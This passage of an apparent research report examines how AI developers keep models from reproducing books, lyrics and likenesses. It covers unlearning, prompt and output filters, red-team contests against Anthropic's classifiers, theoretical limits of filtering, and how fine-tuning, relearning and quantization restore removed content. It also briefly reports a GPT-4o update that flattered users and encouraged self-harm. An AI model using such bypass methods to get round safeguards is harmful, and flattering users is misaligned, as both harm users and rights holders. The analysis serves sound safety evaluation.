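These figures don't rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. Most of their other attempts recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. As a control, they tried the method on a novel published after the models were trained, and it failed every time. The companies have since released newer models, which may reproduce less, but in 2025 anyone with a paid account could have extracted three-quarters of a novel from Gemini for less than the price of a paperback, so an unqualified promise that the model would not reproduce that novel would have been false.

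Companies also sell fine-tuning, in which they train a private copy of the model on a customer's examples. This lets the customer change the model's behaviour without holding the weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then tested them on books left out of the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books by the study's measure, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led to the reproduction of text by more than 30 other authors.

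Cooper argues that the headline percentages are invalid. They count matches of only five words, pooled over 100 attempts for each excerpt, and the summaries supply many of the book's names, events and phrases. GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories still scored 19.4 per cent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which Liu and colleagues treat as almost no extraction. The matching fragments are also mixed with other text, so a reader would need the real book to put them in order. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine.

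When Liu and colleagues tested the models on authors outside the fine-tuning data, average coverage was 48.5 per cent, but only 5.6 per cent of the covered words fell in matches of 50 words or more, which is less than 3 per cent of a typical book. With GPT-4o and Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, however, such long matches covered 68.9 per cent of the book. The 85 to 90 per cent figure therefore doesn't belong in a contract or a lawsuit, but the experiment shows that a safeguard tested on the standard model may not hold once a customer fine-tunes the model.

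### Removing material and suppressing outputs

A developer that finds its model has memorised a book can try to remove the book from the model or stop the model from outputting it. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that doing one does not achieve the other.

Removal, in the strict sense, means producing the model that would have resulted from training without the material. Let U be the unlearned model and R the retrained one, both random because training involves chance. A common definition requires that for every set S of possible models,

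Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in S] + δ

and the same with U and R exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the two have identical distributions. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this goal or an approximation of it, which would exclude much of what now goes by the name.

Even perfect removal does not guarantee what a model will output, because models generalise from whatever data remains. Cooper and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with permissive licences. Its training data had no unlicensed studio pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it could still draw him because he appeared in some people's holiday photographs. Deleting those photographs as well might not be enough, and deleting everything with cartoon mice would damage much else. The example illustrates the difficulty of finding all the relevant material more than a model's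 ability to draw Mickey without having seen him, but a developer faces that difficulty with any famous character.

If a developer leaves every copy of a book out of the training data, the model will almost certainly not recite it. The book-extraction study by Cooper and colleagues included Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 could reproduce only quotations that appear in many other places, such as verses from the King James Bible. The researchers also tested Llama models on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every 50-token passage had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of appearing. Lyrics are harder to leave out because so many websites repeat them.

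The other half of the argument, that suppression removes nothing, has good support. Liu and colleagues found that the version of Llama 3.1 405B without chat training readily reproduced books, while the chat version hardly did. Fine-tuning on Murakami brought most of the text back, so the chat training had hidden it rather than removed it. A filter has a similar limitation, since it can't block Spider-Man unless some part of the system can recognise him.

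The best reply, as with hosted image models, is that a rights holder usually cares about what the model outputs. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) propose two limits on outputs in place of the comparison with a retrained model. A grader agreed in advance decides whether an output provides what the request sought. The model must provide it with probability at least 1 − α on ordinary requests, and fail to provide it with probability at least β on requests for the excluded material. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model would satisfy at least 95 per cent of ordinary requests and release the excluded material in at most 1 per cent of requests for it. The developer may meet these limits with retraining, filters or both.

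This has a practical advantage for contracts because anyone with suitable test requests can check it. A promise about training is harder to verify. Alkhatib and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain assumptions, a developer could produce a false training record showing that it never used a book. Closeness to a retrained model is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. When the researchers changed one layer's weights in five image classifiers by at most 2 per cent in total, accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points.

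The guarantee depends on future requests resembling the test requests. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial prompts can break this assumption. They suggest statistical methods that allow for a change in the requests, but these help only when the change is limited or predictable. They also accept that limiting outputs does not satisfy a law or contract that forbids any use of the material in training.

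For lyrics and books, a promise about outputs is more useful than a promise to remove the text from the model when the developer runs the service. Anthropic's agreement with music publishers to maintain guardrails against reproducing lyrics is one example, and the parties can test compliance song by song. Such a promise is much less useful once a customer holds the weights, because further training or even compressing the model can bring suppressed text back.

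## Filtering prompts and outputs

A developer that runs its model as a service can keep a promise about outputs without changing the model's weights, by refusing a request, altering it or withholding the result. Large services usually use all three methods in sequence.

The simplest step is a list of blocked names. The list must include aliases and spellings in other alphabets, and it also blocks prompts about people who share a name with a film star. Next, a language model reads the whole prompt and either refuses it or rewrites it to be more generic. Another check examines any picture the user has uploaded. After generation, a classifier inspects the output.

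The last step compares the output with a stored register of protected faces, voices, characters or recordings. A program scores how closely the output resembles each entry and flags it if any score passes a chosen cut-off. A reviewer can see which entry matched, and the developer can often protect a new person by adding an entry instead of retraining a classifier.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a recent chain of this kind. A language model first checks the request against the rules. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, checks the text and any uploaded pictures, then the finished image. The service also checks the upload and the prompt together, because an innocent photograph and an innocent-sounding instruction can together produce a malicious edit. The card does not mention a register of protected people or characters.

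Video adds sound, which is harder to check. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the service scanned video frames, descriptions of the scene and transcripts of the audio. A transcript records only the words, so the transcript check would have passed a perfect imitation of Bryan Cranston's voice reading a weather forecast. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says the service also blocked attempts to make music imitating living artists, but it describes no comparison of generated speech with a register of protected voices, which the Disney agreement's exclusion of voices would have required.

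### Uploaded photographs

Concept erasure and careful selection of training data are both meant to keep a model from learning what an actor looks like, but a user can supply that information by uploading a photograph of the actor. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (Chowdhury and Tonmoy, 2026) distinguishes content memorized in training from content carried over from a reference image. Many services deliberately let users carry over a likeness this way, since people like to see themselves in new settings. *DVI* (2025) presents a method that preserves a person's identity from a reference image without extra training. A model could therefore use an actor's photograph to put her in a new scene even if she never appeared in its training data.

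A filter can check the upload or the output. The upload is often easier to check, because it tends to be a clear photograph of a real face and the service can stop before it generates anything. The output check is still necessary for cases where the upload check fails.

*IREU* (2026) offers a partial alternative to filtering. It retrains the image encoder, the part of a portrait generator that turns the uploaded photograph into numbers, so that generated pictures of chosen people look less like their uploads. Other people's faces still carry over. The edited encoder also works in other generators that use the same encoder. But it must in effect recognise a person to suppress her likeness, so it can make the same kinds of mistake as a filter, and it doesn't cover generators that process the photograph through a different component. Most services will therefore still need to filter uploads.

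Simpler rules are easier to enforce with a filter. A ban on all faces requires only a face detector, while a rule that admits only people who have consented requires a comparison with those people, and a rule that excludes protected people requires a comparison with everyone on a list. At its launch, Sora 2 restricted uploads that showed realistic people and blocked real people from its videos, apart from users who had consented through a feature called cameo. By March 2026, OpenAI was accepting photographs of people if the user declared that the people shown had agreed, and it applied stricter checks to the resulting videos. The declaration gives the developer a claim against a user who lies, but it doesn't help the developer detect the lie.

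### Rewriting requests for characters

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well prompt rewriting stops image models from drawing 50 well-known characters, including Batman, Pikachu and Mario. Given only a character's name, the main model tested drew about 30 of the 50 recognisably. When a language model rewrote the prompts first, the number fell to about 14. The rewriter often removed the name but kept a description of the character. Its version of "Mario" still included a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

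Adding a negative prompt helped much more. A negative prompt tells the image model what to avoid, and it takes the place of the empty prompt in the usual guidance formula. With n for the encoded negative prompt, each step of generation uses

f(x, t, n) + s × [f(x, t, c) − f(x, t, n)]

so when s is above 1, the picture moves towards the request c and away from n. With the character's name and ten associated keywords in the negative prompt, as well as rewriting, the model drew only about four of the 50. The pictures still matched the general request, such as a plumber or a cartoon mouse, at least as well as before. Results for a video model were worse. The same combination reduced the number of recognisable characters from about 28 to 11.

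Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, added a further step called PREGen. The system writes 20 variations of the cleaned-up prompt, generates a picture from each, and releases the most typical one. If d measures how different two pictures are, it picks the picture yᵢ with the smallest average distance to the other 19:

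(1/19) × Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over every other picture yⱼ

If only one picture in 20 looks like Mario, the method probably won't choose it, because it will stand out from the rest. The method will choose a Mario if most of the pictures look like him. The table shows the share of the same 50 characters that each of three image models drew recognisably.

| Prompt | No safeguard | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
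|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 56–83% | 3–13% | 1–7% |
| Description of about 50 words, without the name | 27% | 1–3% | 0–2% |

PREGen improves on the simpler method, but the service generates 20 pictures to deliver one. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that ten were enough to match or beat the simpler method. PREGen's pictures may also match the details of the user's request less closely. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025), which tries other ways of instructing the model, also examines how reducing the risk of infringement can make pictures less relevant.

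Both 2024 studies assumed that the system had already identified the character to put in the negative prompt. Identifying the character is easy when the user types "Mario", but it is the hardest part of the job when the user only describes him. The low figures in the table's second row therefore show results after the system has identified the character. A language model could guess the character, as He and colleagues suggest, which should work well for Mario and less well for an obscure character.

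### Descriptions without names

He and colleagues found that even the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. Descriptions of about 60 words produced roughly 48 per cent of the 50 characters, not far below the 60 per cent produced by names.

In the broadest measurement since then, Hoag and colleagues tested 14 image models in March 2026, 11 of them commercial services. On average, the models refused only 7 to 8 per cent of indirect prompts and produced recognisable protected content for 27 to 28 per cent. But three of the services refused about 80 per cent of prompts that named the target, and nearly all such prompts when the target was a person or character rather than a logo.

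The similarity to the 27 per cent in the table is a coincidence, because the newer test includes celebrities and logos and uses a different recogniser. That recogniser also raises many false alarms, so the true figure may be lower. Three of the 14 models had no filters at all, which lowers the average refusal rate. Even so, the gap between named and indirect prompts suggests that the filters rely heavily on names. Prompt rewriting and negative prompts almost eliminated characters in the 2024 experiments, so many services either don't use them in that form or fail to identify the character from a description.

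### How much a second filter adds

A second filter helps only if it catches violations that the first misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of a prompt filter and an image filter on 3,112 images, generated from adversarial prompts covering violence, sexual content and OpenAI's other safety categories. Of these images, 685 broke OpenAI's rules. The prompt filter would have caught 77.2 per cent of the 685, the image filter 87.3 per cent, and the two together 96.1 per cent.

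If the filters' mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss

0.228 × 0.127 = 2.9 per cent

of the violating images. They actually missed 3.9 per cent, so a request that got past one filter was somewhat more likely to get past the other. The second filter was still well worth having.

In the product's "thinking" mode, where the model reasons about a request before drawing, the two filters together missed 12.5 per cent of violating images, a much higher rate than without thinking. But the model produced violating images in only 6.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 22 per cent without thinking. The share of all attempts that ended with an undetected violation was therefore almost the same, at 0.8 per cent with thinking and 0.9 per cent without. The model had probably turned the more obvious requests into harmless pictures, which left the filters with harder cases. A contract that promises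 a detection rate for the filter alone could put a developer in breach after it improved its model, a problem that a limit on what reaches users avoids.

None of these figures separately measures how well filters block unauthorised use of a person's likeness. The closest is in the Sora 2 system card, where OpenAI reports that its safeguards blocked 98.4 per cent of unsafe sexual content that used a person's likeness and allowed 97.6 per cent of harmless content in the same category. But that test treated the sexual content as the violation, so it did not cover non-sexual videos of an actor made without her consent.

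### Classifiers under sustained attack

The strongest evidence that classifiers can resist determined people concerns weapons and comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one classifier before a language model and another after it. They trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and forbid. To change the rules, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples. The output classifier scores the reply token by token and can stop it partway through.

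Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. To win, a participant needed a single strategy that produced detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some participants obtained harmful information.

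That prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions. A more practical version raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 per cent more computing. It stopped over 95 per cent of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone, but human testers had spent their 3,000 hours attacking the prototype.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, improved the design in two main ways. A reply can look harmless without the request that produced it, so their new classifiers assess the two together. They also added a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal numbers and needs almost no extra computation. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier.

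The table compares four versions. A serious breach is a strategy that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The amount of computing is relative to the first row.

| System | Serious breaches | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
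| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system had one serious breach in an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, and that breach took 30 hours to find. The cost clearly fell, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the third system's breach rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 breaches on average, so finding only one is unsurprising. Even at the first system's rate, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12 per cent if breaches were independent.

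A paid contest also doesn't attract every capable attacker. No participant found a strategy that got the third system to answer all eight questions, but expert testers working outside the contest did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system could have a similar weakness that nobody has yet put in the work to find.

One apparent success against the original prototype was due to a software fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. On a service that must not reproduce lyrics, that fault could release more than half of a 200-token song, however accurate the classifier was. A test of compliance with a contract should therefore cover the whole service, including what the user receives before the filter stops the reply.

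### Whether the results carry over to likeness

In one respect, an actor's likeness should be easier to filter than instructions for making a weapon. Someone can disguise the instructions and decode them later, but a face is of little use unless it remains recognisable. The output classifier checks the same picture that the rights holder would complain about, and doesn't have to predict what someone might do with it.

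A filter that enforces a contract, however, must meet a much stricter standard than one that blocks help with weapons, because a single picture can breach a likeness clause. In Anthropic's later tests, an attacker who extracted full answers to five of the eight questions had not caused a serious breach. That makes sense for weapons, because a person without training would need reliable help with many steps.

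Ordinary traffic also makes protected faces harder to filter than dangerous questions to a chatbot. Few people ask about nerve agents, so a classifier can have a low threshold for refusing such questions and still refuse only 0.05 per cent of requests. Requests for pictures of people are common, and unrelated faces can resemble a protected face to any degree, so a stricter cut-off will always block more of them.

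Plain-language rules work better for some exclusions than others. The rule "Do not show Mickey Mouse in any style" is clear enough for a model that can recognize the character. For an actor with only three television credits, the filter may need a reference photograph, and the list of excluded people will change as people join or leave it. Permission can also depend on the user. A studio may have the right to use an actor's face in one film while every other customer is barred from using it, and no classifier can distinguish these cases using only the picture.

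A developer can use Anthropic's methods, especially paying people to attack the system over a long period and measuring refusals on real traffic. But it would need to run the same kind of test with faces, voices or characters before relying on a figure like 0.05 per cent in a contract.

### What theory rules out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can catch everything, and give a short proof for filters that judge text by its meaning. Suppose a filter allows text x and forbids text y. Some reversible rule turns y into x. If the model can follow that rule, it could have produced x as a disguised version of y, and a user who knows the rule can turn x back into y. If a disguised text counts as the text itself, the filter must forbid x too. The same argument applies to every such pair, so the filter must forbid everything or allow everything.

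The proof is valid, but it makes the strong assumptions that the model can follow any rule the user gives it and that the filter doesn't know which rule the user has. A rule designed to turn a whole novel into the word "hello" would have to contain the novel, so the user would gain nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a realistic attacker must choose the rule without knowing the output, as with ordinary encryption. A service could refuse to release text it can't read, but this would also block some legitimate uses.

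The paper's second argument is more relevant to contracts. A user can collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something forbidden. For example, if a lyrics filter allows short quotations, a user may be able to piece together a complete song. Checking outputs one at a time can't prevent this. The developer would need to track what each account has received, which fits the paper's position that filtering is a security problem and needs access controls and user monitoring.

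*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that do much less computation than the model. Its main result uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a fixed amount of computation to open. If an attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, the model can do enough computation to open it, but the filter can't distinguish it from an innocent prompt.

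This result assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that innocent prompts are varied enough. It proves only that some models cannot be protected in this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in the proof is contrived. The result doesn't show that any present service behaves like that model, but they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later.

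They also prove a limit on output filters that holds even when the filter does more computation than the model. But the proof depends on harm that is difficult to recognise, such as a business plan that covertly excludes certain customers. They concede that an output filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to recognise in the output. Likeness is closer to this easy case, although borderline resemblances mean that the filter would not be trivial to build. For faces and characters, the theory is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on prompt filters alone than against using output filters.

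In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay looked for such a limit in practice. They placed filters around a range of language models and gradually raised the number of queries the filters could make. The rate of harmful outputs fell but levelled off above zero. Most of the filters and the test for harm relied at least partly on keywords, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of a well-trained classifier.

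### Ten million requests

False alarms can restrict a filter's usefulness more than theoretical limits do. Suppose 10,000 of a service's ten million requests seek excluded content. A filter that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 9,900 requests correctly and 99,900 wrongly.

- Excluded requests that get through: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- Innocent requests that the filter blocks: 9,990,000 × 0.01 = 99,900

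The filter correctly blocks 9,900 requests, but these are only 9 per cent of all the requests it blocks. The developer will hear from ten times as many wrongly blocked users as rightly blocked ones, and will probably feel pressure to loosen the filter.

Adding a second filter with the same error rates can reduce either missed requests or wrongful blocks, depending on how the service combines the two. Suppose the filters' mistakes are independent. If the service blocks a request when either filter flags it, about one excluded request gets through, but nearly 199,000 innocent ones are blocked. If it blocks only when both flag the request, it wrongly blocks about 1,000 but lets 199 excluded ones through. Anthropic's two-stage systems use a version of the second arrangement, with a first stage that flags requests readily enough to miss very little.

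How well account suspension works also depends on the filter's false-alarm rate. If the filter has a 1 per cent miss rate, a determined user has an even chance of getting past it within 69 independent attempts. Suspending the user after three blocked requests reduces that chance to about 3 per cent. But with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, 58 per cent of innocent users who make 300 requests will also be blocked at least three times. The developer would need to review cases before suspending people, or reduce the false-alarm rate first.

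### Long registers

A register has a further problem, because every new entry is another chance for a false match. Suppose it holds 10,000 protected faces, and the chance that an innocent face matches any one of them is one in a million. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 per cent.

A service that generates five million innocent faces a day would flag about 50,000. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take about 139 hours a day. With a million protected faces, the filter would flag 63 per cent of innocent ones and be useless. To keep false alarms at one in 10,000 with the original register, the error rate per comparison would have to fall to one in 100 million. That would require a stricter cut-off, which would miss more real likenesses.

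Published tests use much shorter lists. Chowdhury and Tonmoy listed 50 copyrighted characters and other protected subjects, with five pictures of each. Their program flagged 138 of 139 videos made from those pictures and passed all 112 videos of invented subjects. With a sample of that size, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.6 per cent, which is too weak a guarantee for a large service.

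The test was also easier than real use. The program compared the videos with the same pictures they were generated from, whereas a user would probably upload a different picture. The two groups of videos also came from different generators, so some of the program's success may be due to differences between the generators. The program averages all the frames of a video before comparing them with the register, so it could miss a protected character who appears for one second in a long clip. Enforcing a contract that counts a single recognisable appearance as a breach requires checking individual frames or short segments, which again means more comparisons and more false alarms.

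Developers can use the request to reduce the number of comparisons. If the prompt or upload points to ten possible people, the service can compare the output with only those ten, which cuts the chance of a false match from about 1 per cent to one in 100,000. This works when a user names an actor or uploads her photograph. If an indirect prompt gives no such clue, the service has to search the whole register or accept that it will miss some likenesses.

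## What changes when the customer holds the weights

All of these filters depend on the developer running the model. A developer can deliver a filter with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who has the model can trivially disable the filter. Account bans stop working too. The customer's prompts never reach the developer's servers, so the developer has no logs to check and no account to suspend.

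The developer also loses the ability to correct a mistake. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. Delivering weights to a single customer under contract is less drastic, because the developer at least knows who has them, but one employee with a storage drive can still copy the weights and publish them.

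That leaves the choice of training data, concept erasure or unlearning, and the licence. The licence binds only people who accept it, and further training (relearning) can bring back content removed by erasure or unlearning.

### Retraining an image model

*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same relearning test on two very different image models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX. The test requires the erased model's weights and a copy of the original model. It took about two and a half minutes for Stable Diffusion and about five for FLUX on one data-centre graphics card. The table shows how often a recogniser found the erased content before and after relearning, averaged over the erasure methods tested.

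| Erased content | Erasure methods | FLUX, before | FLUX, after | Stable Diffusion, before | Stable Diffusion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 6 | 7.6% | 50.5% | 8.6% | 40.3% |
| Violence | 6 | 21.3% | 71.4% | 39.0% | 59.9% |
| Van Gogh's style | 3 | 5.3% | 22.0% | 9.3% | 48.7% |
| Picasso's style | 3 | 11.3% | 73.3% | 16.0% | 85.3% |
| Entities | 2 | 13.0% | 60.0% | 14.5% | 62.0% |

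No erasure method did well on both models. After relearning, MACE allowed less nudity than any other method on Stable Diffusion (20 per cent) and more than any other on FLUX (58 per cent). A developer therefore can't rely on results from one model to choose a method for another. The study has no separate category for named actors or characters, so its figures are only a rough guide to how well a likeness would stay erased.

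The attack in this test requires the original model, and anyone who has that model can run it instead of repairing the erased one. The results are strong evidence that erasure leaves a model easy to restore, but a customer can't use the attack if the developer never released the unerased version.

Other tests come closer to that customer's position. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) restored erased content with ordinary personalisation, the kind of training people use to teach an image model about their own dog. This training needs example pictures of the subject, which are easy to find for a film star.

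*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) measured how quickly further training restored Van Gogh's style to six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which it had been erased. After 100 training steps, each a small update of the weights, four of the models kept the style out of only 1.5 to 18.5 per cent of images. The paper's own method had the highest starting figure, 99 per cent, but fell to zero. The paper suggests that such quick restoration could be useful if the requirement to erase something changes. That would benefit the developer, but few rights holders would welcome it.

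AdvUnlearn held up far better, falling only from 92 to 72.5 per cent. But AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, and this test retrained only the image generator. The result may not hold if someone also alters the text encoder. The same doubt applies to TEA and any other method that leaves the generator untouched.

Personalisation also limits what any erasure method can guarantee. It is designed to teach a model a subject the model has never seen, so it should work even if the developer has removed every trace of an actor's face.

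### Retraining a language model

Retraining a language model on the text it was supposed to forget is a poor test of unlearning, because the training might teach the text again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by splitting the facts to be forgotten into unrelated groups. They retrained the model on most of the groups and tested it on one they had held back. Knowing the year of one historical event barely helps with guessing the year of another, so a large improvement on the held-back facts had to come from information still in the weights.

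The experiments used about 630 facts for retraining, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts from the model's original training, the unlearned model reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for every method tested, including RMU and a form of gradient ascent, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. The questions were multiple choice, so lucky guesses raise both scores, and the share of knowledge recovered is somewhat lower than 88 per cent.

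Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning lasts better when the model learned the facts in later fine-tuning. The TOFU benchmark adds facts about its invented authors this way, so good results on TOFU may overstate how well a model would forget a famous novel.

Newer unlearning methods resist some retraining. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of the removed material, then measured how easily the model could complete an answer when given a short opening. By this measure, one version of NPO stayed close to a model that had never seen the material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that adding its defence to an existing method reduced recovery after retraining, even when the versions with and without the defence had forgotten equally well beforehand.

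How much removed knowledge retraining restores depends on the data available. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of removed or closely related examples fully restored the lost knowledge, while unrelated text did not. Retraining on biology also restored removed knowledge of computer security. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that paraphrases and other indirect substitutes recovered far less than the removed examples.

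That would reassure a company protecting a trade secret, but a publisher can't rely on it because anyone can buy the novel. Extracting a book may not require a copy of it, either. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on Murakami's novels was enough to make it produce long passages by other authors.

### Compression

A customer can also undo unlearning by accident. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, and many customers round the weights to 8 or 4 bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. For a block of weights w and a precision of N bits, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the rounding as

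Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where Δ is the gap between neighbouring rounded values. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.08. The gap is then 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. If unlearning moved a weight by 0.0002, the chance that it now rounds to a different value is about 2 per cent at 4 bits and 32 per cent at 8 bits. At 4 bits, nearly all the weights would round to the same values as those of the original model, which still knew the book.

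Unlearning makes only small changes to a model, to protect its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that common benchmarks use a learning rate, which controls the size of each update, at most about a thirtieth of that used in Llama 3 8B's original training. They found that, with methods that try to protect other abilities, models retained on average 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83 per cent after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. With one method applied to the Harry Potter books, the figure rose from 13 to 89 per cent. Larger updates reduced the problem but risked more damage to the rest of the model.

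Even a tiny change to a weight can survive compression, because a weight near a rounding boundary can cross it, and its rounded value then moves by the whole gap between rounding levels. *QUAIL* (2026) states that compression will very probably cancel unlearning if most weights move by less than half a gap, which is therefore too strong as a general rule. The unlearning method in *KUDA* (2026) is a practical counterexample, since it showed no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

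The result can also depend on how the customer assembles the model. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, put the unlearning into an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the main ones. Four of the seven methods they compared made the model forget. When they simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter, accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 0.8 to 15.1 per cent with one method and from 2.8 to 26.2 per cent with another. When they merged the adapter into the main weights before 4-bit compression, the facts did not come back.

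Khan and Sohel also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but their evidence looks unreliable. At 8 bits, every model scored zero on the facts, including three that had never forgotten them and scored around 60 per cent at both full and 4-bit precision. Harmless rounding would have left those scores near 60. Their remedy kept accuracy on the forgotten facts at about 4 per cent after compression, but accuracy on facts the model was meant to keep was only 4.5 per cent, compared with about 52 per cent under ordinary gradient ascent, so no customer would pay for the model. Until a better remedy exists, it is sensible to test the model in every compressed form the customer plans to use.

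### Making removal last

Researchers have tried to prepare models for retraining by simulating it in advance. In outline, tamper-resistant training looks for

min over weights of [unwanted behaviour after simulated retraining + loss of ordinary ability]

so that a later attempt to restore the behaviour makes slow progress. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight language models, five of which other teams had hardened by this or related methods. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each, with 40 settings per kind. At least one kind worked on every model. On a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1, the worst score for each model was above 0.74, with a loss of no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge.

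Their test measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so it is only indirect evidence about a removed song. But it is a good reason to distrust the figures that inventors report for their own defences. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers that propose such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while tests by other teams found that the best withstood several hundred.

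A different approach is to abandon the old weights. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to copy the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). If T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the next token y after a text x, training minimises

Σ T(y | x) × log [T(y | x) / S(y | x)]

summed over the possible tokens and averaged over many texts. If the teacher has unlearned something, its outputs give the student little chance to pick it up.

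In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed why the starting weights matter. They took a model that had never learned the unwanted material and trained two students to imitate it, one starting from random weights and the other from a model that knew the material. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the teacher, so tests of outputs alone would not have told them apart. But when the researchers retrained both on the unwanted material, the student that had started from the model that knew it picked it up much faster.

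Starting again from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and then repairing it by distillation:

new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

A higher α destroys more of what the old weights held, so the model needs more training to repair. β sets the strength of the noise. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted retraining about as well as one trained from scratch without the material, and took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing.

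The longest of those tests ran for 500 steps, on small models that had unlearned Korean or multiplication. On a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, the method again slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered general test scores by almost 5 per cent, and some rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used a tiny fraction of the original training data. Developers often distil large models anyway to make them cheaper to run, and unlearning first would then add little cost.

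### Leaving the material out from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the strongest published resistance to retraining. They trained language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents and, in one version, a classifier to clear the harmless ones in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training and did not harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

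The retraining still took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards, which almost any business customer could afford. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be harder to get than computing power, and that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. That difficulty doesn't protect entertainment contracts, because a novel costs a few pounds and photographs of a film star are free.

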